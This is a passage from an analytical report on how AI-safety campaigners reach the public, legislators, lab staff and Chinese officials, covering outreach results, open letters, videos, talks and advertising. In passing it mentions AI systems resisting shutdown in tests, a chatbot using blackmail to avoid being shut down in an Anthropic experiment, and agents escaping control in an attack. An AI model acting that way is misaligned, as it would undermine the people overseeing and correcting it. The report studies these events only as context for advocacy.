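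lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the total at 125 by 5 May 2026 and says that about 48.5 per cent of politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Members of the public sent politicians more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings. The emails may also have made meetings easier to arrange, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

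lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest. They compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. Counting from December 2024, ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that they consider its closest equivalent. But García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counting from then lowers the rate to 75 a year, which is still well ahead.

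All these figures come from ControlAI or its allies. The campaign had no comparison group, and politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the message than those who decline. Signing a statement is easier than voting against one's party. The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes, however, that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

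Ministers and their officials have more power over such laws than the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed, and the AI industry has much better access to them than ControlAI does. In government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. A campaign that wants a government bill will eventually need to meet ministers too.

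García Martínez realised she was mentioning next steps too late when a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings them up earlier. A backbencher can, for example, put a question to a minister or sponsor an amendment. She also found that a politician's background mattered more than their party. Those who had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems asked different questions from those who hadn't.

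### AI researchers and company staff

AI companies depend on their employees, who understand the systems and can press for caution from inside, refuse certain work or tell the public what they know. Many employees believe in their company's mission, so calling them villains is likely to fail. Most are also unlikely to sign a statement that commits them to a particular probability of extinction.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter released on 28 July 2026, avoided both problems. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories didn't call for a stop or a pause.

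*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, and nearly a quarter withheld their names. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter.

The letter drew far more support at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The estimate is approximate because it relies on LinkedIn for the number of employees, but it shows that the signatories were a small minority of staff, though an unusually senior one.

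Mowshowitz credits three choices of wording for the letter's success. Its drafters asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, said "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't spell out the threat of extinction. An employee who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign. One signatory at OpenAI called it the first letter of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable".

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling". It opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree whether a bridge has a small or large chance of collapsing, and begin their joint statement by praising the commute it could provide. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity.

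Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but thinks a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. He is probably right, though nobody tested this by circulating a blunter version. Some signatories held stronger views than the letter expressed. Jacob Coxon, for example, signed it as an Anthropic employee six weeks before he resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

The letter also gave others a phrase to use. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged companies to work together to "pace the frontier" (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei used the same words in the title of his essay.

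### Chinese experts and officials

Mutual restraint between the United States and China depends on people in Beijing whom American campaigners rarely meet. There is little public evidence about what Chinese people think of AI risk. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whom will go on to influential careers.

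| Statement or proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 per cent | 7 per cent |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 per cent | 6 per cent |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26 per cent | 61 per cent |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35 per cent | 43 per cent |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 per cent | 64 per cent |

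The students also ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters. But when they chose the AI risk that worried them most, only surveillance got more votes than existential risk. A message about regulation and cooperation would build on what most of them already believed, while one about extinction would need a lot of explanation.

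The survey has serious limits. It dates from April 2024, long before AI agents began attacking companies. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and their answers to the two questions with political implications, on regulation and cooperation, were in line with government policy. Corvino and Li warn that some students may have given the answers they thought were expected.

Chinese officials have their own vocabulary for AI safety. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for "AI safety oversight systems", and the government promotes a Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. More recently, as the account of the Shenzhen meeting showed, Xi said that AI must remain under human control. A foreign scientist who talks about oversight and human control will therefore sound more familiar to them than one who asks for a "pause" or uses Trump's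 term "super intelligence", which Beijing has avoided.

Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, thinks it is reasonable to worry that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that slowed down, so he thinks a push for safety has to win China's cooperation. That means persuading Beijing that the danger is real. His account of how AI could use engineered viruses to kill people might help, because a pandemic would threaten China whichever country's AI had designed the virus.

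One objection is that Chinese leaders who become convinced that AI is immensely powerful may decide to build it faster, as Altman did after hearing similar warnings. They may also suspect a trick. Corvino and Li note that some observers see Western "AI doomerism" as a possible attempt to hold back developing countries, and American chip controls make that suspicion more plausible. Finally, they may accept the danger but not trust the United States to keep an agreement, in which case more warnings won't help.

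Chinese scientists are better placed than American campaigners to answer these objections. Foreign researchers can help by sharing evidence that their Chinese colleagues can check, such as the methods and results of safety tests. The typical mistake is to write for US policymakers and forget that Chinese officials are also reading, as Falcucci accused Amodei of doing.

### Scientists, company heads and familiar figures

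Some audiences will listen to a scientist and others to a pastor. In the environmental study by Brodeur and colleagues, citing scientists rather than the media made little difference, but both sources were anonymous and neither had an obvious interest in the subject. The choice of speaker probably matters more when listeners know the speaker or suspect a motive.

Scientists can speak with authority about how AI works, and they can report what their colleagues think. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), a paper accepted by the journal *Science Communication*, tested messages about scientific agreement in two preregistered experiments. It draws on the "gateway belief model", which holds that when people learn that scientists agree, they adjust their own beliefs and then their support for action.

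The messages made people think that scientists agreed more. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn linked to greater support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The messages' effect ran more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who were confident in scientists.

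This may not apply to warnings, because the experiments were about beneficial uses of AI, and a warning is more likely to cause fear than hope. Researchers also disagree about extinction, so a speaker can't honestly claim a consensus on it. She could still report a survey result accurately, or describe agreement on a narrower point, for example that nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligent system.

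People view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, mainly because they think AI research has unintended consequences. This may matter less for a scientist who warns about these consequences, because she is confirming what the audience suspects.

Company heads know what their systems can do and get attention easily, but many people distrust them. In Seismic's survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei also failed to persuade conservatives in the Engagious groups. Company heads are more useful as witnesses before legislators, who can ask them what laws they would accept.

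Familiar figures from outside technology can reach people who ignore both scientists and executives. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right among the signatories of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In the nanotechnology experiments, people tended to side with experts who seemed to share their values, which suggests that such a mix of signatories could keep the issue from becoming partisan. Such speakers can't explain technical matters like how a model escaped from a test, so they might appear with an engineer who can.

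### Why Jacob Coxon's resignation spread

Departing employees have inside knowledge and have visibly given something up, but most of their warnings have reached few people. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026, writing that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

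*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views within days, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. One user can view a post several times, but the gap is far too large for repeat views to explain.

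Observers have offered several explanations:

- **Colleagues confirmed it.** Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Two other Anthropic researchers backed him too.
- **The public was already angry about AI.** Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned, and was stronger by September.
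- **Recent events made the danger believable.** Noah Smith's guesses, such as the Hugging Face attack, are of this kind.
- **The target was unexpected.** Fortune (2026) notes that earlier public criticism was mostly aimed at OpenAI, while Anthropic presented itself as the company most concerned with safety.
- **It was partly luck.** In an "availability cascade", a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, so they repeat it more. A small early advantage, such as a share by a popular account, can start one.

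Coxon's more specific wording may also have helped. Coxon said who might die, how soon, and who believed it, whereas Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and Sharma said that "the world is in peril".

All of this is conjecture, because nobody can test what a different post would have done in September. The data centre explanation is weaker than it looks, since few people in the August survey opposed the centres out of distrust of AI and its industry. Luck can't be ruled out, because it could explain any outcome. Seniority can't be the explanation, because Coxon was 27 and much less well known than Geoffrey Hinton.

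Campaigners can't plan for a hundred million views, but they can do what Coxon's colleagues did. When somebody resigns or publishes a warning, experts who agree can say so within hours, under their own names.

### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Investors may pay more for a company whose system sounds capable of ending the world, because it also sounds capable of transforming a business. Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his post, anticipating this suspicion.

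He had some evidence for this. He told Curi and Caputo that he had left two months before any of his equity was due to vest, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were exaggerating for publicity. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't establish that the executives are sincere or that he is right about the danger.

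The suspicion is that companies benefit from talk of danger and don't believe it. The first claim can be true without the second, since executives who fear AI may still notice that saying so helps them raise money. The policies a company asks for are better evidence of its beliefs than its public statements. A company that warns of extinction and then lobbies against testing deserves suspicion. One that supports a law letting the government block its own products is putting its business at risk, although this support can also be self-interested, because rules that are expensive to follow can hurt smaller competitors more.

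Sincerity doesn't make insiders popular, either. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. Many listeners will ask why someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent still works on it. An employee who speaks in public needs an answer, and a campaigner who quotes her should expect the same question.

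### The argument for a broader movement

The choice of speakers depends on who belongs to the movement. Transformer describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Some of their signs made sense only to insiders. Most of the public responds to the movement with "Who are you guys?", according to the co-founder of a programme for people who make content about AI safety.

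Transformer argues that the movement needs ordinary people who worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, because politicians respond to what their constituents want. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money and talent, but they have few friends in politics and face a distrust that a nurse or a truck driver doesn't. A former Biden official said that people in Silicon Valley see them as slightly to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

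But new members will have their own priorities. Transformer accepts that existing advocates would have to give up some control over the message, and many of them have feared that popular concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation. A coalition with opponents of data centres might win local bans that don't make AI safer. The coalition could also put off company staff, some of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it was moderate.

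How broad the movement needs to be depends on the goal. With about three full-time advisers and no mass membership, ControlAI recruited 125 parliamentarians, so a small group can win endorsements. Passing a strong law against the industry's opposition is harder. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has raised more than $75 million, and a small group of specialists can't raise that much. Separate organisations that agree on one demand, such as independent testing, could provide the votes for such a law without everyone having to share the same fears.

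### Matching audience, message and speaker

The pairings below are judgements based on the evidence above, since no experiment has compared these speakers across all five audiences.

| Audience | Goal | Message | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Letters, petitions and higher salience | A harm they recognise, a real incident and one action to take | A local person with direct experience, supported by an independent scientist |
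| Voters of the left and right | Votes that depend partly on AI policy | The same specific safety rules for both, with answers to each side's doubts | Someone who shares the audience's values, ideally alongside someone from the other side |
| Legislators and officials | A public position, then a vote or a rule | The danger stated plainly, and a next step within their power | A well-prepared adviser, then colleagues who already support the proposal |
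| AI researchers and company staff | Pressure from inside, and public testimony | A request they can support without condemning their work | Respected colleagues, including senior ones |
| Chinese experts and officials | Limits that both countries adopt and can check | Shared danger, human control and reciprocal testing | Chinese scientists, with foreign researchers who share evidence |

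## Choosing the medium

No medium is cheap and also offers a large audience, a lot of each person's time and full control over the wording. A popular YouTuber can reach a million people in a few days but can answer almost none of their questions. An adviser who meets legislators one at a time can answer all of their questions but reaches far fewer people. A campaigner has to decide which of these advantages her goal requires. A petition needs a minute from each of many people, for example, while changing a minister's mind may take an hour with one person.

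The entries below are rough judgements, and costs vary widely within each medium.

| Medium | Reach | Attention per person | Room for argument | Control over wording | Cost | Goal it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Thousands to millions | Minutes | Moderate | Shared with an editor | Low | Belief |
| Book | Thousands, and more through reviews and interviews | Hours | Very large | Nearly full | Months of an author's time | Belief among people who will explain the subject to others |
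| Live talk | Dozens to hundreds | About an hour | Large | Full until the questions start | Low in total, high per person | Belief among newcomers, and recruiting volunteers |
| Creator's video | Hundreds to millions | Seconds to half an hour | Depends on length | Shared with the creator | Low to high | Awareness and belief |
| Film | Up to tens of millions | One to two hours | Moderate | Usually the filmmaker's | Very high | Making a danger easier to imagine |
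| Open letter | Mostly through news reports | A minute | Small | A compromise among signatories | Low | Showing officials that a group agrees |
| Advertisement | As many as the budget allows | Under a minute | Very small | Full | High | Reminders and petitions |
| Private briefing | One or a few people | Half an hour or more | Large | Full, but the listener can object | High per person | A decision by an official |

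In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it would pursue op-eds, podcasts and press interviews alike because it found their effectiveness hard to measure. It also distinguished durable content from content that reacts to events. Readers can still find answers in a book years later, while a creator can post about an AI incident the same day. Small campaigns can't use every medium, so they need some evidence about what each one achieves.

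### What a single article or video changes

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risk, tested real news items between December 2022 and April 2023. In the first round, 500 American and Dutch people each read one article or watched one video about the danger from AI. Before and after, they listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. Afterwards, 40 per cent either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

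Part of the rise probably occurred because people had just watched a video about AI and extinction, so AI came to mind easily whether or not the video had convinced them. The study also had no control group and didn't test how long the effect lasted, though it cited earlier work in which about half of such effects persisted.

In the second round, 350 Americans each saw one of seven items, with 50 people per item. An item from *The Economist* raised awareness in 52 per cent of its audience, and two from Fox News did so in about 30 per cent. More than 80 per cent of participants trusted *The Economist*, compared with 55 and 62 per cent in the two Fox News groups. The Observatory suggested that reputable outlets work better.

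But the items also differed in content, since the Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI. Of two articles in the same magazine, *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down raised people's estimates of the risk by 11 points, and the other raised them by about 4. The samples were also small, at 50 people per item, so even a gap between 48 and 30 per cent falls just short of statistical significance. Longer articles tended to raise awareness more, though the pattern was weaker for videos.

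The Observatory has kept asking Americans the same open question, without showing them anything first. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) gives the share who named AI among their three likeliest causes of extinction:

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7 per cent |
| April 2023 | 12 per cent |
| April 2024 | 15 per cent |
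| December 2025 | 24 per cent |
| Later in 2026 | 34 per cent |

The latest survey had 300 participants, so its margin of error is about 5 points. They were recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and may follow technology more closely than most people, so the trend is more informative than the 34 per cent figure. The Existential Risk Observatory tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and the summer's incidents. If that is right, campaigners may gain more from explaining a widely reported incident well than from trying to generate attention themselves.

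Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four explanatory texts that each took about three minutes to read. He recruited 20 friends and relatives and 80 people from Prolific, and gave each person one text. The first reported experts' worries, the second explained how an AI might pursue its goals in unintended ways, the third compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and the fourth told a story about a gradual loss of control.

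His write-up gives two sets of results. Across all 100 readers, 79 per cent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risk, and about 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures include people who reported only a small change. The second set covers only the 25 people who read about the eight-year-old, and counts only those who became "moderately" or "much" more concerned (13 people, or 52 per cent) or supportive (14 people, or 56 per cent).

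Wilson concludes that short texts can moderately shift people's concern, citing an effect size of 0.228. But he calculated it by comparing the four texts he tested with each other, so it measures how much their effects differed, not how much any of them changed readers. Those differences weren't statistically significant. He also asked readers how much their minds had changed, which encourages them to report a change, and a fifth of them knew him personally. The pilot shows that people will say a three-minute text affected them, and it cost only $125.71 on Prolific. A larger version with a control group would be a good use of a campaign's money.

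### An hour in a lecture hall

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

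| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5 per cent | 56.9 per cent |
| Median answer | 40 to 60 per cent | 60 to 80 per cent |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Strongly agreed | 73 per cent | 85 per cent |

The question was about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming nobody restrained the AI companies. Respondents chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved up one range, which makes the change look like 20 points, but the average rose by only about 6. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

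The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have engaged more with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already thought disaster at least about as likely as not. The study had no control group, and the speaker was a co-author. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The average estimate rose by about as much as it did after a single article or video in the Observatory's tests. The comparison is loose because the two studies asked different questions of very different audiences, but it gives no reason to think that an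 hour-long talk changes people's estimates many times more than a few minutes of reading or watching.

A speaker can also answer objections on the spot, and people who want to help can sign up before they leave. But the talk had the most influence on people who had heard little or nothing about the subject, and they were the least likely to come, making up only 16 of the 89 respondents. A speaker could reach more of them at events people attend for other reasons, such as union meetings or parents' evenings.

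Most people who hear about a book never read it, and learn its arguments from talks, reviews and interviews. Translations can extend its reach. In March 2026, MIRI (2026) announced that the book was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, with a Mandarin edition expected later in the year. The Mandarin edition could help Chinese scientists explain the danger to their officials, though the book's position is obvious from its title.

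### The turn to online creators

Organisations that study AI risk rarely have a popular YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The creators knew how to keep an audience watching and already had subscribers who trusted them.

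Other groups have also begun to fund creators. The Future of Life Institute has supported 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, asked experienced creators to devote 60 per cent of their videos during the programme to AI's effects on society. One of these creators is Janet Oganah, whose audience is about 70 per cent women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She talks about AI mostly in terms of work, and her viewers might otherwise hear nothing from the AI safety movement.

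Sponsors give up some control over the message. Hank Green, whose channel ran the SciShow episode, wrote in a statement printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts may make him more believable to viewers who share them, but a sponsor can't expect him to argue for a ban on superintelligence in interviews.

The competition for views can also distort a message without anyone intending it. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Some people who saw only the title may now believe that an AI has murdered someone, and because many people never watch the video,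 a title should be accurate on its own.

A month-long camp for creators in July 2026, partly funded by MIRI, took the opposite approach and let them post whatever they liked. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that nearly 60 people lived rent-free in Berkeley on condition that each posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. The organisers hoped that some of the creators would become popular and choose to talk about AI safety. One creator, whose fashion and make-up videos had earned her more than 1.3 million followers, did post about the break-in at Hugging Face.

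Most participants didn't produce a hit. The most viewed video in the camp's feed showed a woman running to hug her best friend. Another participant's video drew more than 6 million views by correcting false claims about how much water data centres use, which is useful but doesn't warn viewers about superintelligence. A MIRI employee who helped run the camp hoped it would beat advertising on "views per dollar", a measure by which the hug video was a success.

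### What a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare AI safety channels more carefully. In Abramovitch and Chen (2025), *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, named after an organisation that evaluates charities, they proposed the following measure:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience, with an average person counting as 1. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. Qm is how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say, on a scale from −1 to 1. The cost-effectiveness is the total divided by the cost of the videos, including the value of the creators' time.

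They estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 ordinary minutes per dollar for paid promotion on YouTube. A Super Bowl advertisement also came to about 8, or 24 after they tripled the figure because Americans are an influential audience. Long podcasts and very short videos did worse than well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

The comparison with advertising overstates the channels' advantage, because most of the advertising figures have no quality weights. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million and produced 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 unweighted minutes per dollar. That is four times the figure for paid promotion, and the rest of his advantage comes from the weights. They gave his audience a high weight because nearly everyone they asked named him first, and three people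 said they worked in AI safety because of him. That is some evidence that he influences future researchers, but little evidence about his effect on voters.

One of the creators they ranked objected that they had badly undercounted the viewing time of his short videos and overstated his costs. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. He also said that viewers watched only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts on average, while the ranking used 33 per cent for channels that hadn't supplied data. Abramovitch accepted that the data contained errors but stood by his cost estimate, because it included weeks the creator had worked unpaid. Scores that can change this much after one creator's corrections aren't a safe basis for choosing between two channels.

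Mox, which runs another fellowship for creators, advertised it with an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. Even if that is right, viewing time is not itself a goal, which was the deeper objection several critics raised. A funder who wants letters to Congress should count the letters, for instance by giving each video its own link to a page where viewers can write to their representative.

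### How many people a popular video changes

Suppose a campaign wants to change people's beliefs and pays for a video that gets 1.6 million views, as ControlAI's did. The other figures below are assumptions. If 40 per cent of viewers watch enough to follow the argument, 5 in 100 of those change their view, and a third of those keep the change, the result is

1,600,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 10,700 people

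The next table varies one figure at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Figure | Lower assumption | People | Higher assumption | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 800,000 | 5,300 | 3,200,000 | 21,300 |
| Share who watch enough | 20 per cent | 5,300 | 60 per cent | 16,000 |
| Share of those who change their view | 1 in 100 | 2,100 | 10 in 100 | 21,300 |
| Share who keep the change | 1 in 10 | 3,200 | 1 in 2 | 16,000 |

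The video changes 160 people under all four lower assumptions and 96,000 under all four higher ones. A campaign normally knows only the number of views, which overstates the audience because one person can watch twice.

The share of viewers who change their minds is probably the most valuable figure to measure. The Observatory's 40 per cent would be far too high to use here, because it counts anyone who named AI or ranked it higher straight afterwards. Before paying a creator to publish the video, a campaign could show it to a random half of about 3,100 people, a large enough sample to detect a 5-point difference in support for a policy. Surveying the same people a month later would help estimate how many still hold their new view.

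At the Harvard talk, 29 people raised their estimate. If a third of them keep the higher estimate, that is about 10 people, so matching the video would take roughly a thousand such talks. But those 10 may be easier to turn into volunteers. The video's 10,700 people are also scattered. If they were all American and spread evenly, each of the 435 congressional districts would have about 25, too few to worry a representative unless most of them wrote to her.

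### Telling viewers who paid

A campaign that pays for a video should disclose the payment whether or not the law requires it, because viewers who learn of it later may feel deceived and may then doubt what was true in the video. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission also expects people who are paid to endorse a product to say so clearly, but its guidance is mainly about commerce and applies less clearly to a video about AI policy.

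Fellowships raise a harder problem, because they support the creator rather than a particular video. Someone who spent July in free lodgings may post about extinction in October without being paid for that video or thinking of it as sponsored, but viewers would still want to know about the lodgings. Critics call such programmes astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that looks like a spontaneous movement. When Transformer asked one participant about this, he said it "does fit the technical definition". Transformer's reporter also watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that argued against taking extinction risk seriously, though an organiser had said he would encourage such videos.

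In a good disclosure, the creator says who paid, what the sponsor wants and whether it approved the script. For example, a creator could say, "ControlAI paid for this video. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but it didn't approve what I say." The sponsor could also publish a list of everyone it supports, so that a journalist who investigates the funding finds nothing hidden.

### Films and the example of *The Day After*

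ABC broadcast *The Day After*, its film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983, and about 100 million Americans watched it. Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast mostly found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy, though the film made many viewers think more about nuclear war. Americans already knew such a war would be terrible. Secretary of State George Shultz also appeared on ABC right after the film to defend the government's policy, so viewers heard an answer to the film before they had time to discuss it.

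The film affected at least one official more strongly. President Reagan had watched it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country needed a deterrent and that there must never be a nuclear war. New American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate them in 1987, four years after he saw the film. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, and nobody can say how much the film contributed.

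A film about AI could affect the public more than this, because many people have never thought about how AI might escape control, or less, because they have no Hiroshima to compare it with. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about the danger, had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but those views don't show how many people watched the film or what they thought of it. MIRI says that the filmmakers interviewed two of its staff but that it had no part in the production. Advocates who appear in somebody else's film may reach far more people than they could alone, but they can't choose which of their statements the filmmakers keep.

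Few campaigns can pay to make a film, but many could screen an existing one. Reagan's reaction suggests that showing a film to twenty legislators and discussing it with them afterwards may be worth the effort, particularly if someone there has a specific bill to propose.

### Advertising and MIRI's November campaign

Advertisers control exactly what their message says, but they have only seconds to say it. In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign called "Do not accept" with the agency Don't Panic. It centres on a short video, which MIRI planned to show in cinemas, along with outdoor advertising in New York. The video presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love and directs viewers to a website.

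*rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, sets out the main criticisms. The campaign doesn't define superintelligence, so some viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI in general. The video also makes viewers feel that extinction would be bad, which they already believed, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. They have to visit the website to find out, and rcc doubts many will. rcc compares the video to an advertisement that says scientists are trying to kill you and gives a web address.

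Two other users defended it. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know about murderous AI from *The Terminator*, and that some respond better when the emotion comes first and the argument later. Seth Herd argued that a society communicates what it cares about through advertising, so a lack of advertisements suggests that few people care. He thinks even a bare reminder is useful to people who have heard of the Hugging Face attack. rcc answered that he had nothing against emotional appeals, but that the emotion has to be connected to what the campaign wants to stop.

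Herd's defence is strongest if the goal is salience. About a third of the Observatory's respondents now name AI as a likely cause of extinction without prompting, and a reminder might lead some of them to treat it as a political issue. For people who have never considered the danger, rcc is probably right. Short messages about extinction did worst in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and people in the Engagious focus groups took the danger seriously once they heard about a real incident.

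The campaign's website supplies much of what the video lacks. MIRI's *Do not accept* (2026) presents five "terms" that AI companies have supposedly accepted on everyone's behalf, and asks visitors to add their names in protest. The first is that AI systems are already escaping control, which the site supports with an account of the attack by some 700 agents. Others concern broken safety promises and the claim that nobody can stop because someone else would build it first. None of the five uses the word "superintelligence", which avoids one of rcc's problems. MIRI could easily improve the video by adding a sentence about the attack, since people in a cinema are unlikely to look up the evidence on their phones.

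*Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a petition from the campaign group Ekō, shows how to make an argument briefly. It points out that nuclear plants have shutdown protocols and aeroplanes have manual overrides, and says AI companies may be building systems without an off-switch. A reader can follow this in ten seconds. But the petition also claims, without giving evidence, that some of the most powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, which is alarming enough without the claim that anyone designed them to.

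AI companies advertise too. In July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial about asking "hard questions", which implied that AI could kill everyone, according to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026). Viewers who see that commercial and MIRI's may not notice that one comes from a company building advanced AI and the other from an organisation that wants to stop its development. A campaign group should therefore name itself in its advertisements and state what it wants viewers to demand, even if that leaves little room for anything else.

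MIRI could test whether its advertising works by running it in randomly chosen cities, then asking people there and in other cities the same questions. It can't tell from the number of signatures on its website, because people who were already worried are the most likely to sign.
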